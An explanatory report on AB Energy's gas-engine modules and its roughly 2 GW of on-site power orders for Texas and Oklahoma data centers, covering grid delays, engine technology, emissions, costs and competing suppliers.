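# AB Energy's 2 GW of on-site gas power for data centers in Texas and Oklahoma

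## Why data centers began building their own gas power plants

On 28 September 2026 AB Energy USA, the American arm of the Italian company AB, announced that it had secured about 2 gigawatts of generating capacity for five on-site data center projects in Texas and Oklahoma. Enerdata's *AB Energy secures 2 GW of power projects for data centres* (2026) reports that the electricity is to come from AB's ECOMAX units, factory-built modules that each contain a Jenbacher gas engine made by INNIO.

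### How much power a data center needs

A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) equates 90 GW with the demand of about nine New York Cities, so 2 GW is roughly a fifth of the city's demand.

Figures for power plants usually give nameplate capacity, the manufacturer's rated maximum output. Operators cannot count on all of it, because some machines will be down for maintenance at any given time. Firm capacity is the output operators can still depend on when some units are out, and developers disclose it much less often.

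A data center's computing load, or IT load, is the power that its servers and chips draw. Its total load also includes cooling, losses in the electrical equipment and everything else on the site. *On-Site Power Generation Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers*, a white paper from COMPASS, a research consortium at the University of Texas at Austin, defines power usage effectiveness as the ratio of total energy to computing energy. At a ratio of 1.25, a site that draws 1,000 MW has 800 MW for computing.

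Depending on these distinctions, the reported size of a project can nearly double. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is planned to have 1.4 GW of computing capacity, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reported in November that the air permit for the campus's power plant covers 620 gas engines with 2,582 MW of capacity. That is about 1.8 MW of engines for every megawatt of computing, and the difference has to cover cooling, losses and spare engines.

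### The meter and the four arrangements

A meter measures electricity where a site's wires join the grid. Everything on the site's side of the meter, including any generator, is "behind the meter". COMPASS limits the term to generation that the customer owns, but a separate power company owns the plant in many current projects, so defining the term by location is more useful.

A site with behind-the-meter power may or may not also use the grid. Holbrook and colleagues distinguish four arrangements and illustrate the grid-parallel one with three versions of a 1,000 MW data center. The table also shows the same site, with an illustrative 1,200 MW plant, under the export-only and off-grid arrangements.

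| Arrangement | On-site plant | Grid connection | Supply at the full 1,000 MW load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | Backup only | Imports up to 1,000 MW | All from the grid |
| Grid-parallel, led by the grid | 250 MW | Imports up to 1,000 MW | 250 MW on site, 750 MW from the grid |
| Grid-parallel, led by the plant | 1,200 MW | Imports up to 1,000 MW | Either source can carry the whole site |
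| Grid-parallel, limited imports | 1,200 MW | Imports up to 250 MW | At least 750 MW from on-site sources |
| Export-only | 1,200 MW | Exports, no imports | All on site, with up to 200 MW left to sell |
| Off-grid | 1,200 MW | None | All on site |

The import limit matters most when equipment fails. If the whole plant fails at the site with 250 MW of imports, the operator must find another 750 MW or shut down that much computing. An export-only site cannot buy power from the grid, but it is still connected, so the spinning mass of all the grid's generators helps keep its frequency steady, whereas an off-grid plant has to regulate its own frequency.

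An on-site plant also has to match the grid's reliability. SemiAnalysis estimates that the average American grid connection delivers power 99.93% of the time, which leaves about six hours of outage a year. Holbrook and colleagues have seen developers plan for 99% or 99.9% while the site runs alone, which leaves about 88 or 9 hours of outage a year. The developers expect to cut that time by a factor of ten once a grid connection arrives as backup.

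Many sites will therefore change category, starting with local generation as a "bridge", connecting to the grid years later, and keeping the engines or turbines in reserve. Press reports tend to call all such plants "off-grid", which can mislead. Titus Low Carbon Ventures, which ordered AB modules in 2025, plans Texas "power parks" that combine gas generation with solar, wind, batteries and a high-voltage grid connection (Sailo, 2025, *Titus secures 673MW generation capacity for Texas data centre projects*).

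### The wait for a grid connection

The wait for a grid connection is four to seven years, according to *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (2026), an essay by Fowlie, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) reports waits of up to a decade.

Part of the delay comes from engineering studies. Supply and demand on a grid must match almost exactly from second to second, so before a large new customer connects, planners study whether it would destabilize the network and which lines or transformers it would need. In some places the network changes so quickly that a study goes out of date before planners finish it, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, an earlier SemiAnalysis report (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025).

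The rest of the delay comes from crowding in the queue for grid connections. Requests used to cost little, so developers filed several for one project with different utilities and waited to see which succeeded. Each request needed a study, so the queue grew, which gave developers more reason to file extra requests. By mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW, and 68% of them came from applicants who did not control the land they proposed to build on. The utility later made large customers commit money, and its pipeline fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) cites this drop as some of the stronger evidence that financial commitments work. The drop also suggests that well over half of that queue was speculative, though serious developers had to wait in it too.

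New power stations face a similar wait, about five years from request to operation for most types, so utilities could not quickly add supply either. Pandey and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that developers in Texas were requesting tens of gigawatts of new connections every month, while barely more than one gigawatt had been approved in the past year. Kent Draper of IREN, an Australian data center company with sites in West Texas, told The Texas Tribune (*Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas*) that IREN could favor renewable power there only because it had started years earlier and secured its grid connection in time.

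### Speed against cost

On-site power generally costs more than grid power. Fowlie cites estimates from RaboResearch, a bank's research arm, of $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour for behind-the-meter gas and $90 to $95 for grid supply. A site that draws 1 GW around the clock uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, so at those prices its owner would pay about $45 million to $660 million more a year for on-site gas.

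Pandey and colleagues estimated that a company renting out AI computing earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, opening six months sooner brings in $5 billion to $6 billion per gigawatt, enough to pay even the highest premium for more than seven years. These figures are revenue, not profit, but even a much smaller gain would exceed the yearly premium.

By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put the cost of a power plant for 1 GW of off-grid computing at about $5 billion, and the revenue an AI model developer can collect from that gigawatt at $100 billion a year, with gross margins above 90%. On those numbers, the plant pays for itself in 20 days. The revenue figure is ten times the earlier estimate, partly because it counts sales of the finished AI service rather than rent for the machines. It also assumes that customers buy everything the machines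 can produce. The earlier estimate was already high enough to justify building the plant.

Fowlie accepts that the premium makes sense for the companies but disputes that it makes sense for everyone else. Much of what the winner of a race gains is business that a rival would otherwise have had, while the public gets the same technology a few months sooner. A fine or charge equal to the damage from pollution will not deter a firm that values each month saved at a very large sum. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, adds that many of these plants are supposed to be temporary but may be cheap enough to keep running for decades. It estimates that if developers built and ran every gas plant they have announced alongside American data centers, the added emissions would equal 10% of the US power sector's 2025 emissions.

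Solar panels with batteries would avoid most of that. Fowlie guesses that few developers choose them because the parts have their own supply delays and a solar farm is hard to move to the next site. Land and storage requirements are also drawbacks. The data center company Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a small data center in Nevada on 12 MW of solar and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, equivalent to about 70 hours of outage in a full year. A gigawatt site would need a much larger system.

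### From Memphis to the whole industry

The most commonly cited example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In 2024 it opened Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 processors for training AI models. The data center reportedly took 122 days to build. Instead of waiting for grid power, xAI rented 16 MW gas turbines small enough to travel by truck and brought in 34 truck-mounted gas engines from the power company VoltaGrid. The engines were Jenbachers, the make that AB uses in its modules.

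Some of the turbines at Colossus ran without permits, Newsroom America noted, and xAI is still fighting the resulting legal battles. The computers' demand also jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts, so xAI had to install 150 MW of batteries to smooth it. Colossus has since connected to the grid and kept its local generation as backup.

Texas developers followed within months. At the end of 2024 the research group Global Energy Monitor knew of 42 new gas turbine projects in the state, and none were at data centers. In January 2025 the builders of Stargate, a computing project for OpenAI, applied for permits for 360 MW of gas generation in Abilene, and a startup called Sailfish proposed a 5,000 MW data center cluster in a town of 940 people. In February the AI startup CloudBurst and the pipeline company Energy Transfer announced a campus near New Braunfels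 with a 1,200 MW plant. These were mostly plans, some from companies with no record of building anything so large.

The established companies followed. OpenAI and Oracle ordered a 2.3 GW plant in Texas in October 2025. By August 2026, nearly all hyperscalers, the operators of the largest cloud services, were pursuing their own gas generation, according to AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026). Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Even Google, which Holbrook and colleagues call historically the most reluctant, is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at one campus.

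Announcements have run far ahead of construction. Cleanview, a market research firm, counted about 90 GW of announced behind-the-meter capacity at US data centers in June 2026 and more than 115 GW by October. It counted 4.9 GW of such capacity in operation and 15.8 GW under construction. BloombergNEF counts 165 GW of US proposals, but EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) stresses that the count is not a forecast of what developers will build. Texas leads by a wide margin, with over 40 GW announced by August.

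Buyers choose among three kinds of machine. In a gas turbine, burning gas spins a turbine that drives a generator. Sizes range from units that fit on a truck, like those at Memphis, to about 400 MW. A gas engine uses pistons, like a car engine, and produces 0.5 to 20 MW. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction without a flame, which greatly reduces some pollutants. The machines differ in efficiency and price, but Pandey and colleagues observed that the supplier who can deliver soonest tends to win the deal. Meta's on-site plant in Ohio has five different types of turbines and engines, apparently because those were the ones available. Engines have gained the most from this preference for fast delivery, since many turbine makers are sold out until after 2030.

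### Who does what in a project

An on-site plant usually involves several companies, and a press release from one of them may contain little about the others. A manufacturer such as INNIO makes the engine. A module builder such as AB adds the generator, controls and exhaust treatment and ships the result as a unit. A power developer buys the modules, builds the plant and sells its electricity. The data center developer constructs the buildings, and the tenant installs the computing equipment.

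AB's *The 250-megawatt energy core of the new U.S. data centers* (2025) describes the first half of the chain, from module builder to power developer. AB agreed to manufacture 75 ECOMAX modules in Italy, around INNIO engines, for Conduit Power, an independent power producer that will serve data centers in Texas and Wyoming. At the Shackelford County campus, VoltaGrid fills both roles. It packages Jenbacher engines into 25 MW units, as INNIO (2026) explained when announcing a later order, and it holds the air permit. Vantage Data Centers is building the campus, and OpenAI is the tenant.

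Projects divide the risk in different ways. xAI built its Memphis plant for itself. Some data center developers include the power plant in the price of the building, which can then exceed $20 million per megawatt. In other projects, the tenant signs separate contracts for the data center and its power. If either is late, the tenant may have to pay for the other while it stands idle.

Financing is also difficult because each party waits for another. Lenders want to see a creditworthy customer on a long contract, and customers want a believable delivery date before they sign. The power developer can offer that date only after paying deposits on equipment, and it needs the lenders' money to pay them. One party has to commit first, and Holbrook and colleagues found buyers, mainly of turbines, who had put down deposits without having a data center site.

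## AB Energy and its gas-engine modules before the data center orders

Before its data center orders, AB built much smaller power plants. Angelo Baronchelli, a farmer's son with a diploma in electrical technology, founded the company in 1981, when he was 21, in Orzinuovi, in the northern Italian province of Brescia. According to AB's *Group* page, the company first built electrical and automation systems for farms. In 1996 it began designing the containerized ECOMAX module, and in 2007 it opened its first foreign branch, in Madrid.

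ECOMAX made AB a specialist in cogeneration, which means producing electricity and useful heat from the same fuel. A gas engine turns less than half its fuel's energy into electricity, and most of the rest leaves as heat. A factory that would otherwise burn gas in a boiler can use that heat instead. AB's Italian customers include the food company Granarolo, the district heating network in Rovereto, and the drinks maker Spumador, which takes steam and chilled water as well as electricity.

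The second line of business is renewable gas. Manure and other organic waste give off biogas as they rot, and an engine can burn it directly. In 2019 AB also began selling equipment that purifies biogas into biomethane, called renewable natural gas in the United States, which can replace ordinary gas in a pipeline.

AB's reliance on Jenbacher engines goes back to this farm trade. GE (2016), which then owned the Jenbacher business, reported that the two companies had signed a multiyear agreement in 2011 to supply biogas projects across Europe. Subsidies drove a boom in such projects that peaked in 2012 and then faded, so AB turned to existing plants. It bought 115 Jenbacher engines and offered to swap them for farmers' engines that were due for an overhaul, which saved the farmers days of lost production.

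Company profiles published by GE, Energy Live News (2019) and AB (2025) show how the group grew. The average sizes follow from the totals.

| Date | Plants installed | Total capacity | Average plant | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2011 | 500+ | 800 MW | 1.6 MW | 350+ |
| 2016 | 1,100+ | 1,300 MW | 1.2 MW | 600+ |
| 2019 | 1,250+ | 1,600 MW | 1.3 MW | Not given |
| 2025 | 1,950+ | 2,250 MW | 1.2 MW | 1,300+ |

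The five projects in the September 2026 announcement average about 400 MW, more than 300 times the size of AB's average plant. Their combined capacity nearly equals all the cogeneration capacity AB installed in its first 44 years.

AB Holding, the parent, controls about 30 companies. One builds the plants, another leases them to customers, and AB Service maintains them with about 350 technicians. AB's *Financial results* page gives a yearly production value above €400 million, but only the group's financial partners can see the detailed accounts there, so outsiders have little information for judging how large an order the company can handle.

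AB's American arm, AB Energy USA, has operated since 2014, according to AB (2026), although an earlier company release gave the date as 2012. It worked from New Jersey, with offices in California and Puerto Rico, and sold to hospitals, greenhouses, factories, dairies and wastewater plants. AB's *Cogeneration for the Healthcare Sector* (2021) describes a typical job, a single ECOMAX 12 that supplies the Aria Jefferson Health hospital with 1,137 kW of electricity and up to 1,309 kW of heat. In 2022 AB Energy USA announced its first American project to turn biogas into renewable natural gas.

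### How a module works

The number in an ECOMAX module's name is its approximate output in hundreds of kilowatts. The ECOMAX 33, the model Titus ordered, produces about 3,300 kW from a Jenbacher J620 engine, and the ECOMAX 44 produces about 4,400 kW. AB assembles and tests the modules in its 40,000-square-meter factory in Orzinuovi and ships them in blocks, which leaves less to build at the site.

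Natural gas enters through a gas train, a series of filters, regulators and shut-off valves. An electronic valve then meters the gas into the incoming air, and a turbocharger compresses the mixture. Because the gas mixes with the air before compression, the engine can take gas at low pressure. Gas turbines need a high-pressure supply, and often a separate compressor to provide it.

The engine is a lean-burn design, which mixes the gas with much more air than it needs to burn. The extra air absorbs heat and keeps the flame cooler. Nitrogen and oxygen from the air form nitrogen oxides (NOx) mainly at very high temperatures, so a cooler flame produces less of these pollutants. Because a lean mixture is hard to light, each cylinder has a small pre-combustion chamber where a spark ignites a richer mixture, sending jets of flame into the lean mixture in the cylinder.

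The burning gas drives the pistons, which turn a crankshaft at 1,500 revolutions per minute. That speed suits Europe, where the grid runs at 50 cycles per second (Hz). A generator with four magnetic poles produces two cycles per turn, so it has to spin at 1,800 revolutions per minute to match the American frequency of 60 Hz. American modules have a gearbox between the engine and generator to raise the speed, which reduces output by about 1%.

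A J620 producing 3.3 MW of electricity also gives off about 3.2 MW of heat that can be recovered from the water around the cylinders, the lubricating oil, the compressed intake mixture and the exhaust. In a cogeneration plant, heat exchangers transfer this heat to users. If nobody needs the heat, large radiators called dry coolers release the engine's heat to the outside air, and the exhaust leaves hot, at up to 386 °C on the ECOMAX 33.

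A control system adjusts fuel and air and tracks temperatures and emissions, while AB's technicians monitor the plant remotely. The system also lets many modules work as one power station. Before a module joins the others, its controls match its voltage, frequency and timing to theirs, because connecting it out of step could cause a surge of current that damages the generator. The controls then divide the load among the running engines. When the plant runs without the grid, which engineers call island mode, the engines hold the frequency steady by burning more gas as demand rises and less as it falls. AB offers batteries and flywheels to help with sudden changes in demand, such as those from AI computing.

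A plant with many small machines loses less capacity when one fails. A site with 34 J620 modules has a nameplate capacity of 113 MW and can still deliver 103 MW with any three out of service. Three turbines with the same total capacity would drop to 75 MW if one stopped. At low demand, the operator can also switch some engines off and keep the others near full output, where they are most efficient. But the operator has more machines to maintain. A 1 GW plant needs about 300 J620s, with 6,000 cylinders in total, before any spares.

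AB advertises plant availability of "up to 100%". Jenbacher (2026) puts the engines' first major overhaul at 60,000 operating hours, or almost seven years of continuous running, but they need shorter stops for routine service well before that. A plant with enough spare engines can come close to 100% availability, even though no single engine can be available all the time over its life.

### Ratings and heat rate

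The output, heat and efficiency figures below are 60 Hz ratings at full load from Jenbacher (2023). The start times come from INNIO's *Jenbacher data center solutions* for a special version of the J620 and from GE (2012) for the J624.

| | J620 | J624 |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinders | 20 | 24 |
| Displacement | 124.8 liters | 149.7 liters |
| Electrical output | 3,331 kW | 4,459 kW |
| Recoverable heat | 3,172 kW | 3,957 kW |
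| Efficiency at the 500 mg/m³ NOx setting | 45.2% | 46.4% |
| Efficiency at the 250 mg/m³ NOx setting | 44.4% | 45.5% |
| Start time | 45 seconds (fast-start version) | 5 minutes |

The J624 gets its higher efficiency largely from two turbochargers in series. INNIO's current product pages list slightly higher maximum outputs for both engines, 3,485 kW for the J620 and 4,477 kW for the J624.

The 45-second start depends on keeping the engine warm and lubricated on standby. The controls respond in 5 seconds, the engine reaches full speed in another 10, and the load climbs to 100% over the next 30. This version trades some performance for the faster start. Jenbacher's *Other Engine Types* page rates it at 3,091 kW and 43.0% efficiency, so it burns about 6% more gas per kilowatt-hour than the best current J620. That tradeoff is reasonable for backup power, which rarely runs, but poor for a plant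 that runs all year.

Power companies usually express efficiency as a heat rate, the fuel energy a plant burns for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. American engineers measure it in British thermal units (Btu). One kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu, so:

heat rate = 3,412 / efficiency

At 45% efficiency, the heat rate is 3,412 / 0.45 = 7,582 Btu per kWh.

That figure is based on the fuel's lower heating value, which excludes the heat that water vapor from burning gas would release if it condensed. The higher heating value includes that heat. GE's J624 sheet states that its efficiency figure uses the lower value, and the newer sheets follow ISO 3046, an engine standard that does the same. American gas suppliers bill by the higher value, which is about 11% greater for natural gas. Using the higher value, the same engine has an efficiency of about 40.5% and a heat rate of about 8,400 Btu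 per kWh. A developer who budgets with the data-sheet figure will underestimate the gas bill by about a tenth.

Real plants use somewhat more fuel. INNIO's fuel-use figures have a 5% tolerance, and AB's *Technical Details* page says that its performance values are nominal, not guaranteed, and that the totals exclude the electricity used by the module's auxiliary equipment. Even at 8,400 Btu per kWh, a plant delivering 1 GW around the clock would burn about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day.

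### What the catalyst removes

Lean combustion limits NOx, but not enough for many regulators, so AB adds selective catalytic reduction (SCR) to the exhaust. AB's *Il reattore DeNOx SCR* (2022), an Italian product catalog, explains the process. A nozzle sprays urea solution into the hot exhaust, where the urea breaks down into ammonia. The mixture then flows over a porous catalyst, where the ammonia reacts with the NOx to form nitrogen and water vapor. A second catalyst removes carbon monoxide, leftover ammonia and unburned hydrocarbons other than methane.

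INNIO sets the engine for NOx emissions of 250 or 500 mg/m³, and this treatment can keep those of an ECOMAX 33 below 75 mg/m³. At full load, the module uses 8.5 liters of urea solution an hour. A 1 GW plant with 300 such modules would need about 60,000 liters a day, so trucks would have to deliver it regularly.

SCR does not remove carbon dioxide (CO2). Deganello's *Brescia-based Ab ready to supply CHP plants for data centres*, a press report on AB's American orders, wrongly says the Conduit modules would have SCR systems "to cut CO2 emissions". The English text is a machine translation, which may explain the error. AB's own release on the order mentions only environmental standards. The urea adds a little CO2 as it breaks down, about 2 kg an hour on an ECOMAX 33, compared with about 1,500 kg an hour from the engine.

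The engine sheets show that a lower NOx setting reduces efficiency by about 0.8 percentage points. Cleaning the exhaust with a catalyst therefore has a small indirect benefit, because the operator can leave the engine at its more efficient setting and burn nearly 2% less gas. AB also sells equipment that recovers CO2, and its data center brochure shows an exhaust flange where a customer could attach a capture system, which is a separate purchase.

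### Whether the power is "lower-carbon"

When AB Energy USA opened its Texas headquarters in March 2026, it described its product as "lower-carbon power" without saying what it was comparing it to. In its data center brochure, AB promises "significantly lower emissions compared to power only solutions", meaning plants that make electricity and waste the heat. That claim depends on the customer using the heat.

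An ECOMAX can cut emissions at a hospital or food factory that uses the engine's heat. Suppose the engine burns 100 units of gas and produces 45 units of electricity and 43 of useful heat. A boiler with 90% efficiency would need 48 units of gas to supply that heat. Subtracting those 48 units leaves 52 units of gas for the electricity, which lowers the emissions attributable to each kilowatt-hour from about 450 grams of CO2 to about 235. If the heat is wasted, the ECOMAX is a power-only plant and the figure stays at about 450 grams. Large combined-cycle gas plants on the grid, which use turbine exhaust to run a second, steam-driven turbine, reach about 60% efficiency and so burn a quarter less gas than the ECOMAX for the same electricity.

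Data centers need little heating, but an absorption chiller can use heat from the engine to cool them. Inside the chiller, water evaporates at very low pressure and draws heat out of the cooling loop. A salt solution, usually lithium bromide, absorbs the vapor. Heat from the engine then boils the water back out of the solution, the vapor condenses, and the cycle repeats. The process needs only a little electricity for pumps, whereas an ordinary chiller uses an electric compressor. AB calls the combined production of electricity, heat and cooling "trigeneration" and has sold it to factories for years.

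Gas engines supply heat at temperatures that suit absorption chillers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Absorption Chillers for CHP Systems* (2017) notes that single-stage chillers, which run on hot water or low-pressure steam, are often paired with piston engines, and it lists data centers among the sites with steady cooling needs. These chillers deliver 0.70 to 0.79 units of cooling per unit of heat. At 0.74, the heat from one J620 provides about 2.3 MW of cooling. If computing uses four-fifths of the engine's electricity, the computers give off about 2.7 MW of heat, most of which the chiller can remove.

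The fuel saving is much smaller than one might infer from those numbers, because electric chillers need far less than a megawatt of electricity to provide a megawatt of cooling. Johnson Controls' *1 Gigawatt AI Factory Blueprint* (2026) presents a full design in which every gas engine has its own absorption chiller. The company, which makes these chillers, advertises a 43% cut in CO2 from the chiller plant, but the whole site saves only 8,746 of roughly 102,600 therms of gas an hour, or 8.5% (a therm is 100,000 Btu).

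Even 8.5% is a favorable estimate. It applies to peak conditions, and in cooler weather electric chillers need less power, or none if outside air is cool enough. It also assumes that the alternative is electric chillers with dry coolers, which give a power usage effectiveness of 1.35, against 1.23 for the absorption design. Electric chillers with evaporative cooling reach 1.27, which reduces the absorption design's advantage to about 3% of the site's electricity, but they use a lot of water. AB says in its brochure that cooling can take as much as 40% of a data center's energy, compared with 20% in the Johnson Controls baseline.

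The saving may not lower emissions. Johnson Controls offers developers a choice between burning less gas and using the freed electricity for another 97 MW of computing. At an illustrative gas price of $4 per million Btu, the fuel saving would be worth at most $31 million a year. The extra computing would bring in about $1 billion a year at the rental rates that Pandey and colleagues estimated. Most developers would presumably choose the computing, in which case the plant would burn as much gas and emit as much CO2 as before, while running more computing.

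Absorption chillers also add equipment to projects whose main attraction is speed. They need larger cooling towers or dry coolers than electric chillers because they have to release the engine's heat as well as the computers'. The Johnson Controls design includes 12 more gas-fired chillers for every 110 MW of computing, to cover start-up, very hot days and breakdowns. In its release about the 250 MW Conduit order, AB called the modules "cogeneration plants" but named no use for their heat. It discussed heat recovery as a requirement of EU law that could help it sell to data centers in Europe.

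AB also bases its low-carbon case on fuels that customers might buy later. The engines can already run on biomethane if someone supplies it. INNIO says owners could convert them to run entirely on hydrogen in the future, with the cost and timing worked out case by case. A module that runs on pipeline gas and releases its heat through dry coolers emits about 450 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. It also emits some unburned methane, a much stronger greenhouse gas that AB's catalyst is not designed to remove.

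## Orders for gas engines, September 2025 to September 2026

AB's first large data center order came from a power developer that was still looking for tenants. On 11 September, Titus Low Carbon Ventures (2025) announced a supply agreement with AB Energy USA for 673 MW of gas engines at the power parks it was planning in Texas. AB would deliver up to 202 ECOMAX 33 modules. Titus expected the first campus to start up in mid-2027, with 400 MW running by the fourth quarter of that year and the rest by mid-2028.

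In November, Conduit Power ordered 75 of the same ECOMAX modules, totaling 250 MW, for data centers under development in Texas and Wyoming. With earlier purchases of about 50 MW, the order brought Conduit's total to roughly 300 MW for off-grid sites in 2027.

| | Titus | Conduit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Supply agreement for up to 202 modules | Purchase orders for 75 modules |
| Capacity | 673 MW | 250 MW |
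| Capacity per module | 3.33 MW | 3.33 MW |
| Location | Texas | Texas and Wyoming |
| Due | 400 MW by the end of 2027, the rest by mid-2028 | 2027 |
| Other equipment on site | Solar, wind, batteries, grid connection | Batteries |
| Tenants | In talks | Not named |

In both orders, the capacity per module equals the full rated output of a J620 engine, so the totals are nameplate capacity with no allowance for spares. The firm capacity depends partly on how the buyer divides the modules among sites. With two modules out of service at each plant, Conduit's 75 modules could deliver 243 MW if they were all at one plant, but a total of 230 MW if they were divided among three.

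The Conduit order is the firmer of the two. Conduit had signed purchase orders for a fixed number of machines, while AB's agreement with Titus was for up to 673 MW. Titus was still talking to possible tenants and had hired the investment bank PEI Global Partners to help it raise capital. After the Conduit deal, AB's president, Baronchelli, told Deganello that it was "certainly the first of this size" for the company, although the Titus agreement was already two months old and more than two and a half times as large. Baronchelli may have been speaking loosely, or AB may not yet have regarded the Titus agreement as a firm order.

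A project can stall without a tenant. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes Project Matador, a giant campus that its developer, Fermi America, lists as under construction. Satellite images have shown no noticeable building work there for months. Fermi has not signed a tenant, so it cannot raise the money to build. Titus faced the same problem when it signed with AB, though its first phase was much smaller.

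In March 2026, AB Energy USA said it had secured projects "in the league of 1 GW" across power generation and data centers, but did not list them. The Titus agreement, the 75 Conduit modules and Conduit's earlier purchases add up to about 973 MW, so they could account for the whole figure. If so, almost 70% of the total depended on Titus taking every module in its agreement. The announcement that Enerdata reported, of about 2 GW for five projects, followed six months later.

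### What a module costs

Deganello valued the Conduit order at more than €200 million. For 250 MW, that is more than €800 per kilowatt, or about €2.7 million per module. At the exchange rate S&P Global used in mid-2026, €800 is about $920.

The contract also includes maintenance for a period that neither company disclosed, so the modules alone cost less than the contract value. Baronchelli acknowledged that American tariffs have an effect but did not say who pays them.

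Besides the modules, the cost of a working power plant includes land, foundations, the gas pipeline, and the transformers and switchgear that connect the engines to the data center. Conduit also plans to install batteries at every site. Liberty Energy, which supplies on-site power, told investors in July 2026 that battery capacity at its data center clients averages half the gas capacity. At that ratio, Conduit would need about 125 MW of batteries.

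Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant powering 1 GW of computing would cost $5 billion, which gives a rough idea of how much these other items cost. At the Shackelford County ratio, such a plant would need about 1.8 GW of engines, which would cost about $1.7 billion at $920 per kilowatt. On these figures, the modules account for a third of the plant's cost.

The engines cost less than half as much as AB's modules. INNIO's managers said in the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Analyst Call* (2026) that a 1.1 GW order made up less than 30% of the roughly $1.5 billion in data center orders the company took that quarter. If INNIO booked the whole order in that quarter, the price was at most about $410 per kilowatt. The comparison is rough, because that customer bought the larger J624 and took some of the engines without containers. The rest of AB's price has to cover assembly, exhaust treatment,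 maintenance and AB's profit.

The Conduit order was worth two-fifths of the €500 million in revenue that AB hoped to reach in 2025. At the same price per kilowatt, the Titus agreement would be worth about €540 million, more than AB's revenue target for the whole year. Baronchelli said AB was building a second factory in Orzinuovi to double its production capacity and expected it to be ready by mid-2026.

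### Whether Titus can make power 70% cheaper

Titus claimed its power parks would cut a data center's electricity price by over 70% compared with parks that rely only on the grid. It was seeking tenants at the time and gave no prices for either kind of park.

Fowlie cites grid prices of $90 to $95 per megawatt-hour, so a 70% cut would leave about $28. By the same estimates, on-site gas costs at least $100, so the engines cannot produce the saving. Fuel alone costs about $34 per megawatt-hour at 8,400 Btu per kilowatt-hour and $4 per million Btu. Gas would have to cost less than about $3.35 per million Btu to bring fuel down to $28, and that would leave nothing to pay for the engines.

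The saving would therefore have to come from wind, solar and sales to the grid. If the engines supplied only a fifth of the data center's electricity, at the low estimate of $100 per megawatt-hour, they would add $20 to the average price. To reach an average of $28, the other four-fifths would have to cost $10 per megawatt-hour, far less than wind and solar farms usually charge. This calculation favors Titus, because engines that stand idle most of the time cost more per megawatt-hour.

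To close the gap with grid sales, a park whose electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour would need to earn $32 from those sales for every megawatt-hour its tenant uses. For a steady 100 MW data center, that is $28 million a year, and Titus would have to pass all of it on to the tenant. The park would also need spare power when prices are high, but prices tend to rise when wind and solar output is low, which is also when the data center needs the engines.

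A campus also has to be connected to the grid before it can sell anything. Titus plans to run its engines without the grid if necessary, so it can open before a connection is ready. Its first tenants might then have to wait years for the promised discount.

INNIO makes a more modest claim, that the operating cost of an engine already in place can stay below the price of grid power. This is plausible, since at $4 gas the fuel cost of $34 is about 63% below the low estimate for grid supply. A seller can get close to Titus's figure by leaving out maintenance and construction, but a tenant pays for both.

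### Why buyers turned to engines

Data center developers compete with electric utilities for gas turbines, and manufacturers cannot keep up with demand. S&P Global reported that Siemens Energy had a backlog of about 60 GW at the end of its second fiscal quarter of 2026 and that an executive described the market as "supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained". According to the energy training company EUCI, Siemens Energy expected to deliver 15 to 16 GW in the year, so its backlog equaled about four years of deliveries. Its chief executive, Christian Bruch, put the wait at about three years and said demand from American data centers had led other customers to postpone decisions.

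A buyer who cannot wait can take over someone else's order. In the clearest public example Holbrook and colleagues found, the new buyer paid 16% above the original price for a place in the queue, or 46% once all costs were included. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* reports that, in a larger deal, the AI company Anthropic took over 1.7 GW of orders from a firm called OnePWR. The price works out at $2,000 per kilowatt, more than twice that of AB's modules, though the two deals may cover different equipment and services.

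Utilities buy far fewer piston engines, so the engine makers had more capacity to supply data centers. They have also expanded faster. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. In September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers of engines and other generators that had off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier.

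Buyers can choose between a few very large engines and hundreds of small ones. Everllence, a German maker of large engines, is supplying 24 engines of about 20 MW each to an off-grid data center in the United States, with deliveries from mid-2026. Magazine Industry USA's *Wärtsilä powers Texas data center with 790 MW engine plant* describes a similar order for 42 engines from the Finnish manufacturer Wärtsilä. The Houston company Enchanted Rock, now known as ERock, builds 0.5 MW generators around a V12 engine adapted from trucks. Meta and Anthropic have each signed deals with it for 300 to 500 MW. In December, Proctor (2026) reported another agreement in *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus*.

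A 480 MW plant needs 24 of the Everllence engines, 144 ECOMAX 33 modules or 960 ERock generators. Everllence advertises an efficiency of up to 50%, against about 45% for a J620, so its engines would burn about a tenth less gas. But losing one Everllence engine cuts the plant's capacity by 4%, compared with 0.7% for one AB module. Holbrook and colleagues consider ERock's small engines much simpler to install and maintain than a conventional turbine plant. AB's modules are small enough to arrive largely assembled, and a gigawatt takes hundreds of them, compared with thousands of ERock's generators.

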